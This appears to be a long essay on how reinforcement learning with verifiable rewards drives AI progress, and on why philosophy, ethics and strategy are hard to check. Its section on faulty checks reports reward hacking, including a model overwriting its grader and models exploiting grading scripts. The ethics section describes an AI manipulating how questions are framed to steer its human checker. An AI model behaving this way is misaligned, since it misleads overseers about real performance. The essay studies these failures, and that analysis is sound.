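Researchers have since changed many details of GRPO. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two common changes. DAPO discards groups in which every answer has the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to groups with lopsided rewards. Companies have also applied the method well beyond mathematics competitions. *AGPO* (2026), for example, adapts it to judge the relevance of search advertisements at JD, a Chinese online retailer.

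Most of the public evidence comes from fairly small models. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model. Of these, 44 use one from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measure how faulty checks affect the training of agents, which work through long tasks with tools. The leading companies say little about how much reinforcement learning they do.

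The best public estimates of the scale at those companies come from Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. Ord estimated that the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, used about 1% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That share then grew quickly. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that the company had used as much computing on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that level.

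Ord, a philosopher, was mainly interested in how much all this extra compute improves performance. OpenAI had published two charts showing how o1's AIME score rose with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question. Increasing thinking time a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits this estimate. Its score rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

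Scaling up reinforcement learning was good value while it made up a small share of training costs. Doing ten times as much raises the total cost by about 9% if reinforcement learning initially costs 1% as much as pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if the two initially cost the same. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would require a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody can afford.

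Reinforcement learning is inefficient because each check provides so little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem may run to 30,000 tokens and be marked right or wrong only once, at the end. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining from the same amount of computing.

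Ord's figures are rough. They come mostly from one company's results on one examination, OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord calls the million-fold figure an educated guess. The figures also assume that the method stays the same. Ord worried that companies may have lost the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence, but thirteen months later a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI did not stall on checkable problems, thanks to some mixture of better pretraining, better methods and longer thinking.

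The inefficiency probably matters more for fields without automatic checks. If experts graded as many attempts as R1-Zero made, at $50 each, the grading would cost about $266 million. Grading ten times as many would cost $2.7 billion and, by Ord's rule, improve the model about as much as letting it think for three times as long. Grading programming exercises with tests would cost almost nothing in either case.

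### Does the training create ability or draw it out?

Some researchers think RLVR teaches a model to reason in new ways. Others think it only makes the model use more often what it had already picked up in pretraining. The main evidence comes from a measure called pass@k. You let a model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is right. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each try,

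pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model with a 1% chance per try has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did much better when given one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models matched and then surpassed them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In a separate run, training raised the share of training questions solved in one try from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

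An imaginary test with two problems shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem 40% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 rises from 21% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also read some answers by hand, since a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 very hard grade-school questions it had solved at least once. The team concluded that RLVR stays within what the base model can already do. But distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, seemed to add something new, because it raised the score no matter how many tries the model was given.

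One reply is that the training was too short. A 2025 paper on ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that it expands the set of problems a model can solve. Another reply is that the pass@256 score doesn't show which problems a model gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds that the model learns to solve some that the base model couldn't solve in 256 tries. It stops solving a larger number, so the total falls. Restricting the training updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

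Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features (patterns of internal activity) linked to reasoning. Their scores are initially indistinguishable from zero and rise steadily during training. The paper interprets these features as signs of an ability that RLVR built from scratch. That may be right, though a score near zero could also come from an ability that was already present but very rarely active.

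The most careful recent comparison, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Yang compared 20 released models trained this way with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, and divided the improvement into three parts. Finishing means reaching an answer before the token limit, reliability means being right more often once finished, and reach means solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Finishing accounted for 82% of the change where the original model often ran out of tokens, and reliability accounted for most of the gain where it had enough. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

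Even that small figure may be too high. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled new answers or read the old ones. ProRL v2, a successor to the prolonged recipe, was one of the 20 models, and at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers. However, all 20 started from models that could already reason at length, often because of distillation, so reinforcement learning had less to add.

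Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion with a one-billion-parameter model. Its first-try accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over 13 saved stages of training, but it could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 tries. That figure also rose slightly, to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues found a fall, so RLVR evidently doesn't always narrow what a model can solve.

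For models of this size, RLVR seems mostly to bring out abilities the base model already has, and occasionally to add a little. It's much less clear whether this holds for the largest models of 2026. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the question. Nobody would expect a base model to write 17 million lines of correct Lean in 256 tries, or even 256 million, but a long proof is made of many short steps, and the base model might have been able to write each one.

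Even if RLVR adds no new abilities, it can still cause a feedback asymmetry. A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 256 answers is right. Sudoku solutions are easy to check, so a developer could skip the training, run the base model many times and keep the correct grid. Someone with 256 essays on insects, one of them excellent, has no such easy way to find it. That person needs a model that is reliable on the first try. RLVR mainly improves this kind of reliability, but it does so in fields where answers can be checked.

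### Learning from random rewards

An experiment published in June 2025 gives some support to the drawing-out view, that training brings out abilities a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, which is not much more. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain from them must have come from somewhere else.

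Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much each training step can change the model. Random rewards should encourage and discourage any behaviour about equally, so their effects should roughly cancel. But clipping affects common and rare behaviour differently, and on balance it favours what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing out computer code, which worked well on these problems. After training on spurious rewards, it did so in over 90% of answers, up from 65%. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from the same training.

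Another possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the model's gains from random rewards, finds that such rewards help a Llama model little or even harm it, and attributes the difference to test questions in the pretraining data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while the Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised questions and finds no discernible improvement on another test, LiveMathBench.

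Memorisation can't fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They trained copies of one OLMo model saved at different points in its development. The early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. With copies saved after the developers had begun training the model on carefully chosen, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards did very well. Two copies that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so starting accuracy was a poor guide to how much a copy could improve with training.

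Training on random rewards does not reliably draw out a model's latent abilities. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run takes a real check, so the lack of one in philosophy still matters.

### When the check is wrong

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task. Ten solve it, and another 30 pass the check without solving it, perhaps because the check tries only three inputs and the programs have the correct outputs for those inputs written into them. Training reinforces all 40, so three quarters of the attempts it reinforces are reward hacks.

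All 40 passing programs get the same advantage, about +4.9, because the formula doesn't distinguish cheats from real solutions. If training makes both more common at the same rate until every attempt passes, the model will produce 750 cheats and 250 real solutions per 1,000 attempts. The developer will see the pass rate climb from 4% to 100%, while the true success rate rises from 1% to 25%. A better test that caught 27 of the original 30 cheats would accept 13 programs, of which 3 would be cheats.

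Random mistakes do much less damage than exploitable ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much a check with random errors still teaches:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If a check accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is J, and the model learns at roughly 70% of the normal speed. A model that is nearly always wrong will still get most of its rewards for wrong answers. But if the check accepts wrong answers at random, the ones it rewards have little in common for training to reinforce, and their effects tend to cancel over many rounds. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate.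 But a Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30%.

Training can fail if the model learns to trigger a flaw in the check. Another experiment in the survey used arithmetic tasks and a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model solved only 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% when the check was accurate. A model exploits such a flaw only if it finds it and triggering it earns enough reward. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model never exploited it.

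Real tests have many flaws, and tests of code can pass programs that are wrong. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from open-source software, and an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks researchers sampled. Checkers for mathematical answers tend to make the opposite mistake. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, often written in a different notation. Rejecting right answers wastes many good attempts, but it doesn't teach the model to cheat.

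Weak tests don't always do harm. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, leaky tests on simple Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points but left performance on new problems almost unchanged. The worst results come when the model can alter the check itself. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, learned to overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, it hacked the grader in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved 1.2% of the problems.

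Models also exploit grading flaws after training is finished. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 13 leading models worked on tool-use tasks graded by scripts. The models exploited flaws in the scripts at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Tightening the scripts cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks as before.

Counting how often models cheat also requires a way to check for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search the records of its evaluations for actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. AISI had not specifically prompted any of the evaluated models to cheat. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the language model doing the search may miss some cases.

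Even code, then, is only as checkable as its tests. But programmers can usually improve a bad test once they know about it. A broken program fails on some input, and whoever finds that input can add it to the tests. In the work that produced the 28.5% figure, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for a total of $3.60.

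## Why philosophy, ethics and strategy are hard to check

People who work on strategy, philosophy and ethics learn much less from their failures than programmers do. A bad strategy usually fails, but too late and too ambiguously for the failure to be much use in training, while a bad philosophical theory may never fail at anything. In ethics, it isn't clear that there is a right answer apart from what people would come to accept.

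### Strategy gets its results late

Suppose a sound plan for entering a new market works 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. A company thinks its plan is equally likely to be sound or poor, tries it, and succeeds. It should now be 60% confident that the plan was sound, only slightly more than the 50% it started with. Luck would average out over thousands of similar plans, but the company gets only one result, and that result may come long after the AI model it was meant to train is obsolete.

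Opponents make strategy even harder to check. If a plan works, rivals will study it, so the same plan may fail next time. A record of successful strategies therefore goes out of date, while a record of collapsed bridges mostly stays useful.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, uses the term "conceptual research" for research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he points out that some of it is hard to evaluate only because the evidence hasn't arrived yet. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, were hard to grade in 2025. But people can grade forecasts that cover only the next few months or were made long ago. They can also look at safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for systems that wouldn't do much harm if the argument were wrong.

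Short-term forecasts and historical cases are useful proxies, but they don't quite test strategy. Over a month, the best forecast is often that little will change. A model that learns this could score very well and still be badly wrong about a decade in which a lot changes. Historical cases cover longer periods, but the model has usually read how they turned out. A ten-year question that was settled last month only partly avoids this problem, because the model may have read about the first nine years. Planners can also break a strategy into smaller claims, such as that a rival will cut prices within six months, and score those. But someone still has to judge which claims the strategy depends on, and that judgment is a large part of the skill.

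### How people become wise anyway

People do acquire some strategic judgement despite these difficulties. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts announced the results of an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which drew 90 entries. The two biggest prizes went to Rudolf Laine and Thane Ruthenis, who both tried to explain what wisdom is and where it comes from.

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises Laine's essay, which distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation means solving a problem by searching through the options on the spot, as a chess player does when working through possible replies. Amortised optimisation means applying the stored results of past experience or computation, as when a position just looks bad to the player. Laine thinks a lot of wisdom is amortised, and that people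 get much of it from written knowledge and from cultural evolution, in which practices that served earlier generations survive.

Cultural evolution is a sort of check, but it can take centuries. It works best when the world changes slowly, so Laine expects amortised optimisation to become relatively less important, though probably not irrelevant, as AI speeds up change. Nobody has inherited much wisdom about managing advanced AI, for example. Laine suggests that AIs could help by running simulations, but thinks they would struggle to fix a strategy that relies on the wrong paradigm. That seems right, since a simulation would tend to contain the mistaken assumptions of whoever set it up.

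David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the judges, objected that inherited practices can be foolish. An arrow-maker is wise to follow the traditional method because generations of archers have tested it, but it is unwise to copy every custom without asking where it came from. Manley added that many ideas become common because they spread easily, whether or not they help anyone, which is a form of reward hacking over a very long timescale.

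Ruthenis defines wisdom as a set of rules for judging other rules. Suppose a shopkeeper always matches a rival's price cuts. This wins back customers every time, but a wise shopkeeper also predicts what will happen years later, when the rival has learnt to exploit the rule. Ruthenis holds that someone with enough effort and computing power could in principle work out such wisdom from a good enough model of the field, and that AIs would be wise. If so, strategists may not need to wait for outcomes as much as it seems. But they would need an accurate model of how rivals behave over many years, which they find hard to test. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, liked the essay's ambition but thought that many of its claims lacked supporting arguments.

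### Philosophy has no outcome to wait for

Philosophers often test theories against imagined cases. One theory is that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you glance at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly conclude that it is three o'clock. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know the time. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, and most think they refute the theory.

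Carlsmith describes the usual aim in philosophy as reflective equilibrium, the best overall fit between general principles and judgements about cases. The judgements serve as tests of a theory and carry a lot of weight, but a philosopher may discard one if it conflicts with an otherwise excellent theory. Programmers sometimes decide that a test is wrong too, but they can ask what the customer wanted the program to do.

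Able people can study a philosophical question for decades and still disagree. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, to which nearly 1,800 philosophers responded. On Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one, so if the puzzle has a right answer, at least 31% got it wrong. They also split into three roughly equal groups over whether ethics is mainly about duties, consequences or character. They agreed much more on some other questions, and about four in five accepted that there is an external world and that people can know about it.

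Agreement doesn't show that a philosophical judgment is correct. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, explains why in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023). In recent experiments with proper controls, ordinary people have mostly given the same verdicts on thought experiments as philosophers do, but they may all be relying on the same heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually works, and so making the same mistake. For example, it seems obvious that taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. If that were true, you could remove grains one at a time until only one was left, and that grain would still be a heap.

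Many philosophers treat a widely shared verdict as enough to refute a theory. Williamson calls this method "error-fragile" because one false verdict can permanently rule out a true theory. He also thinks it is rash to assume that all the standard verdicts in a field are right. If a field relies on 60 of them, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is less than 5%.

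A theory that fits every verdict will then fit the mistakes as well. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x, and a scientist records the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), the last of them wrongly. The curve

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6

passes through all four points, but at x = 10 it predicts 130 instead of 10. The best straight line misses every point slightly and predicts 12.8. Scientists call the first result overfitting. Williamson thinks philosophers risk the same thing when they make a theory more flexible so that it can accommodate every verdict, and recommends simpler theories, which let false verdicts stand out.

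A scientist can discover a mistake by taking another measurement. A philosopher can think of another case, but must judge it with the same human judgement as before, so a shared heuristic that caused the original error may cause a matching one. A model trained on philosophers' verdicts would have the same problem. Its developers could test it on verdicts held back from training, but a model that had learnt the shared mistake would pass because those verdicts would contain the mistake too.

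### A debate that may have no last round

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019) explains the difficulty more generally. It describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. On this account, philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is painfully slow. From the outside it looks like an endless debate, in which people judge the answers so far by proposing arguments, replies, and replies to those replies.

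A philosophical argument is good only if it survives the best reply, and that reply is good only if it survives the best answer to it. Suppose someone argues that insects have moral standing because they avoid things that damage them. Someone else replies that a robot vacuum cleaner avoids falling down the stairs. The first person answers that a vacuum cleaner has only a simple sensor, and the other asks why a more complicated sensor should make a moral difference. To score the opening argument properly, a judge would have to score everything that could follow.

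Dai says that a proof can settle any debate in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two in which people find and fix flaws. Dai compares this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

Dai hasn't proved this, and some philosophical debates seem to have ended. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of logical positivism, roughly the view that a statement has no meaning unless logic or observation could verify it. Serious philosophers once believed this. Today's philosophers plausibly know that it is false, but they have no separate test to confirm it.

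Dai also compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, a General Turing Machine can keep changing its answer. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right. For example, to answer Turing's question of whether a given program ever halts, the machine writes "no", runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program halts. It makes at most one change and always ends up with the right answer, but if the answer is still "no" after a thousand years, you can't tell whether that is final.

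Philosophers may be in the same position. They could already have the right answer to Newcomb's problem without being able to tell that no better argument will come along. They may even be worse off, because the machine in the example is sure to reach the right answer eventually, and nobody has shown that philosophers will. A developer needs to score an answer now, and can compare it only with the current state of the debate.

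In the comments, one reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them more if they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human thinkers. Dai replied that the models might all fail on classes of problems that nobody had tested them on, because nobody had yet realised those problems existed.

Another commenter thought Dai misunderstood what philosophers do, arguing that they are bad at answering questions but good at asking them and at separating out manageable pieces for another science to work on. Ruthenis's prize essay similarly defines philosophy as finding new ways to divide reality into areas that people can study separately. People could eventually check this kind of philosophy by seeing whether the new field makes progress, so it would be more like strategy.

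But Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for better ways to divide up the world. In Manley's view, a question belongs to physics rather than the philosophy of physics if evidence could in principle decide it. If that is right, philosophy is hard to check partly by definition, because people stop calling a question philosophical once they find a way to test the answers. This makes the contrast with engineering easier to understand, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an answer to one of the remaining questions.

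### Is philosophy really an exception?

Williamson thinks philosophers exaggerate how unusual their subject is, and calls the belief that philosophy is utterly unlike everything else "a somewhat narcissistic delusion". In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), Williamson argues that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science like physics. Williamson's lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?*, in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series, uses "science" broadly, to mean any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. This includes mathematics and history, neither of which relies mainly on experiments.

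Part of the case is that mathematics is less different from philosophy than Dai suggests. Every proof starts from first principles that mathematicians accept without proof, so it ends the debate only for people who accept those principles. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that people believe these principles because they can see that the consequences are true, much as physicists believe a law because it explains what they observe. Williamson thinks philosophers can support their theories in the same way. This is a fair correction, but mathematicians who disagree about first principles can still use Lean to agree on what follows from them, which is usually all they need.

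Williamson also thinks philosophy makes more progress than people notice. They miss it because they expect philosophy to discover laws, when much of science advances by building better models. For example, biologists who wonder why species tend to have two sexes and not three can invent a three-sex species, give it reasonable rules for mating, and calculate what goes wrong. Philosophers have built models of knowledge that computer scientists and economists now use, and models of meaning that linguists use. Still, in Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he describes philosophy as a very old but still "very immature" science.

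Mathematical models make philosophy a bit more checkable. Williamson says that using one takes precise mathematical knowledge of how the model behaves and a rough sense of how it resembles the real thing. A computer can check the mathematics. Experiments and observations often help biologists assess the resemblance, but philosophers have to rely much more on judgement.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that, on this view, if AIs can automate the natural and formal sciences, they should be able to automate philosophy too, since otherwise philosophy would be an exception. It gives two more specific reasons. Philosophers and scientists use overlapping methods, so an AI that can use the scientists' methods should be able to use the philosophers' too. And if philosophy advances through thousands of small contributions instead of a few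 strokes of genius, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post nevertheless tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

Dai replied in the comments that people have partial formalisations of science and mathematics but nothing remotely similar for philosophy. Mathematics has logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, a rule for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Dai admits that these formalisations are far from perfect, but asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand it so much less well.

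The reply is strongest for mathematics, where formal logic gives developers a check they can use in training, and weaker for science. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require working out what every possible program does. Scientists discover their errors through experiments, as they did for centuries before Solomonoff induction existed. Philosophy's lack of a formal theory may matter less than its lack of anything that could serve as an experiment.

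Someone who accepts the argument from checkable feedback could agree with nearly everything Williamson says. Williamson claims that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, but the sciences differ enormously in how easily people can check the work. A mathematician can check a proof with Lean, while a historian can't rerun events to test an explanation of why an empire fell. An AI that learns from checks might therefore automate mathematics long before history, and philosophy could lag just as far behind without being an exception. The April post's conclusion follows if AIs have automated all of the sciences, including those with poor feedback, but not if they have automated only those with good feedback.

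The point about small contributions has a similar weakness, because many copies of an AI would make progress only if something sorted their good papers from their bad ones.

### If philosophy only clarifies language

Dai and Williamson both expect philosophers to produce theories that could be true or false. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein often think instead that philosophical problems come from confusions about language, and that a good philosopher clears them up without offering a theory. For example, someone might worry about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner has replaced every plank, until a philosopher points out that "same" can mean having the same parts or having the same continuous history. Language models are already good at spotting ambiguous words and rewriting muddled sentences, and developers have commercial reasons to make them better at both. If philosophy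 consists only of clearing up confusions about language, AI may not lag behind in it for long.

The person with the problem can provide a rough check by saying whether it has gone away, but people can stop worrying about a question for bad reasons. In the Filosofisk supplement interview, Williamson objects that clarifying language also relies on assumptions that other people can dispute. A philosopher may insist that you must mean either A or B when you could have meant something else. A model could do the same, and a user who hadn't thought of a third meaning would probably be satisfied.

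### Ethics may have no answer apart from us

About 62% of the PhilPapers respondents leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26% leaned against it. If the realists are right, ethics has the same problem as the rest of philosophy, but if they are wrong, it isn't obvious what an ethical answer could be checked against.

Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to cover both possibilities. It is philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is correct in some deeper sense. Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people whose moral practices work well enough in ordinary life may have to decide what those practices imply about medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend them. People might still care a great deal about extending them in their own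 way, even though that way is complicated, dependent on accidents of human psychology, and hard for them to describe.

Teaching an AI to do this might be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics. Intelligent aliens would probably arrive at the same arithmetic as humans, but might not share their moral views about pigs. Humans might also disagree with each other about pigs, even after reflection, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whose reflection should count.

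Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy. The bigger worry is that they might instead do some other kind of philosophy that comes just as easily to them. Both kinds could produce fluent, consistent and well-argued answers, so graders who look only for those qualities could miss the difference.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why ethics might be harder than other conceptual research. First, whether a new technology is safe has an objective answer, so an AI that has learnt to reason well about other things may naturally reason well about that too. The same may not be true of human ethics, though Carlsmith isn't sure how much difference this would make. Second, ethics is even less empirical. People who argue about the safety of a future system can practise on systems whose results they will see, but people who argue about moral questions never get a result.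 They can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but that doesn't show whether the opinion is right. For example, a model that learnt ethics by matching respectable opinion in ancient Athens could have scored very well while defending slavery, as Aristotle did.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truths are facts about what people would value under certain ideal conditions, an AI should find them easier to discover, because it can verify what people would value. This would at least give ethics a ground truth and make it more like strategy in that respect, although in strategy the result arrives too late. But nobody has reflected under ideal conditions, and people would first have to agree on what those conditions are.

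Asking people also affects what they think, whereas persuasion doesn't change a thermometer's reading. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell that a person will give different answers to a question depending on how it presents the question. The AI could then choose which verdict it gets from the person who is supposed to be checking it.

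## How far AI has come in each field

If the argument is right, AI should have improved most between 2024 and late 2026 in the fields with the best checks, and less where checks are slower, noisier or more disputed. Mathematics fits this prediction very well. Some fields with middling checks don't, and philosophy is hard to place because there is so little evidence about it.

### Mathematics

In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

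Somebody already knew the answers to those problems, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof that Alpöge found with Claude is better evidence that AI can contribute something new. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check on the University of Waterloo's servers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied on only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas.

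The part of the work that a computer could check was finished in a day, but understanding the proof, which a computer can't check, is taking longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with Claude and two other AI tools, and by 22 November the draft ran to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean version has no such gaps, so nobody needs to doubt the theorem.

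One theorem can't show how fast a field is moving, so FrontierMath is better evidence of speed. The proof is better evidence of how far AI can get, although a mathematician worked on it alongside the AI.

### Software

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure doesn't measure how much work people put into directing and reviewing the code. For example, an engineer might reject three versions of a function before accepting the fourth, and the function would still count as written by Claude.

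In 2025, METR, a group that tests AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on automated tests than on human review of the same code. METR gave the model 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when people read the code that had passed, they found none of it ready to merge (add to the project without changes). It tended to lack documentation or tests of its own, or to be untidy in ways that would annoy the next programmer. The sample was small and the model is now several generations old, so these percentages don't indicate how models perform in 2026.

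AI can also be stronger in one checkable field than in another. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate scores for some fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both fields have good checks, so something else, such as each company's priorities, must explain the models' different strengths.

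### Choosing experiments

Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a way to check part of this ability, even though it seems impossible to check.

They wrote eight research tasks in machine learning, on subjects such as choosing the text for pretraining a model. The AI under test plays the researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. This goes on until the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor or five days have passed. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each became the baseline. (The coding agent's role is a sign of progress in software too, since it carried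 out long series of experiments from plain descriptions.)

The main score is the processor time the best expert needed to reach a certain result, divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

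This is evidence against the view that AI will do badly at whatever people call judgement. It is much weaker evidence against premise 1, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the researcher sees a score after each successful experiment. The skill may be hard to put into words, but it can be checked very well in this setting.

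Jaffe and Sherburn also tried removing the check. In a "messy" version of four tasks, they told the model that a hidden score existed but didn't show it the score or explain how it worked. The ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and for the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are in the direction the argument implies, but with only four tasks, neither is statistically significant. The human experts didn't try the messy version, and their performance might have fallen just as much.

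The models were particularly weak at judging what a result meant. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores vary when nothing has changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. The models also showed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. But it found no new components in the experts' submissions either, labelling 20% as tuning of known recipes, 72% as combinations of known parts and 8% as modifications.

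TasteVal covers only part of research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval, that AI could not yet automate AI R&D.

### Judging proposals without results

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test with a confusingly similar name, gives very different results. It tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody carried out the proposals, so expert preferences served as the right answers. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

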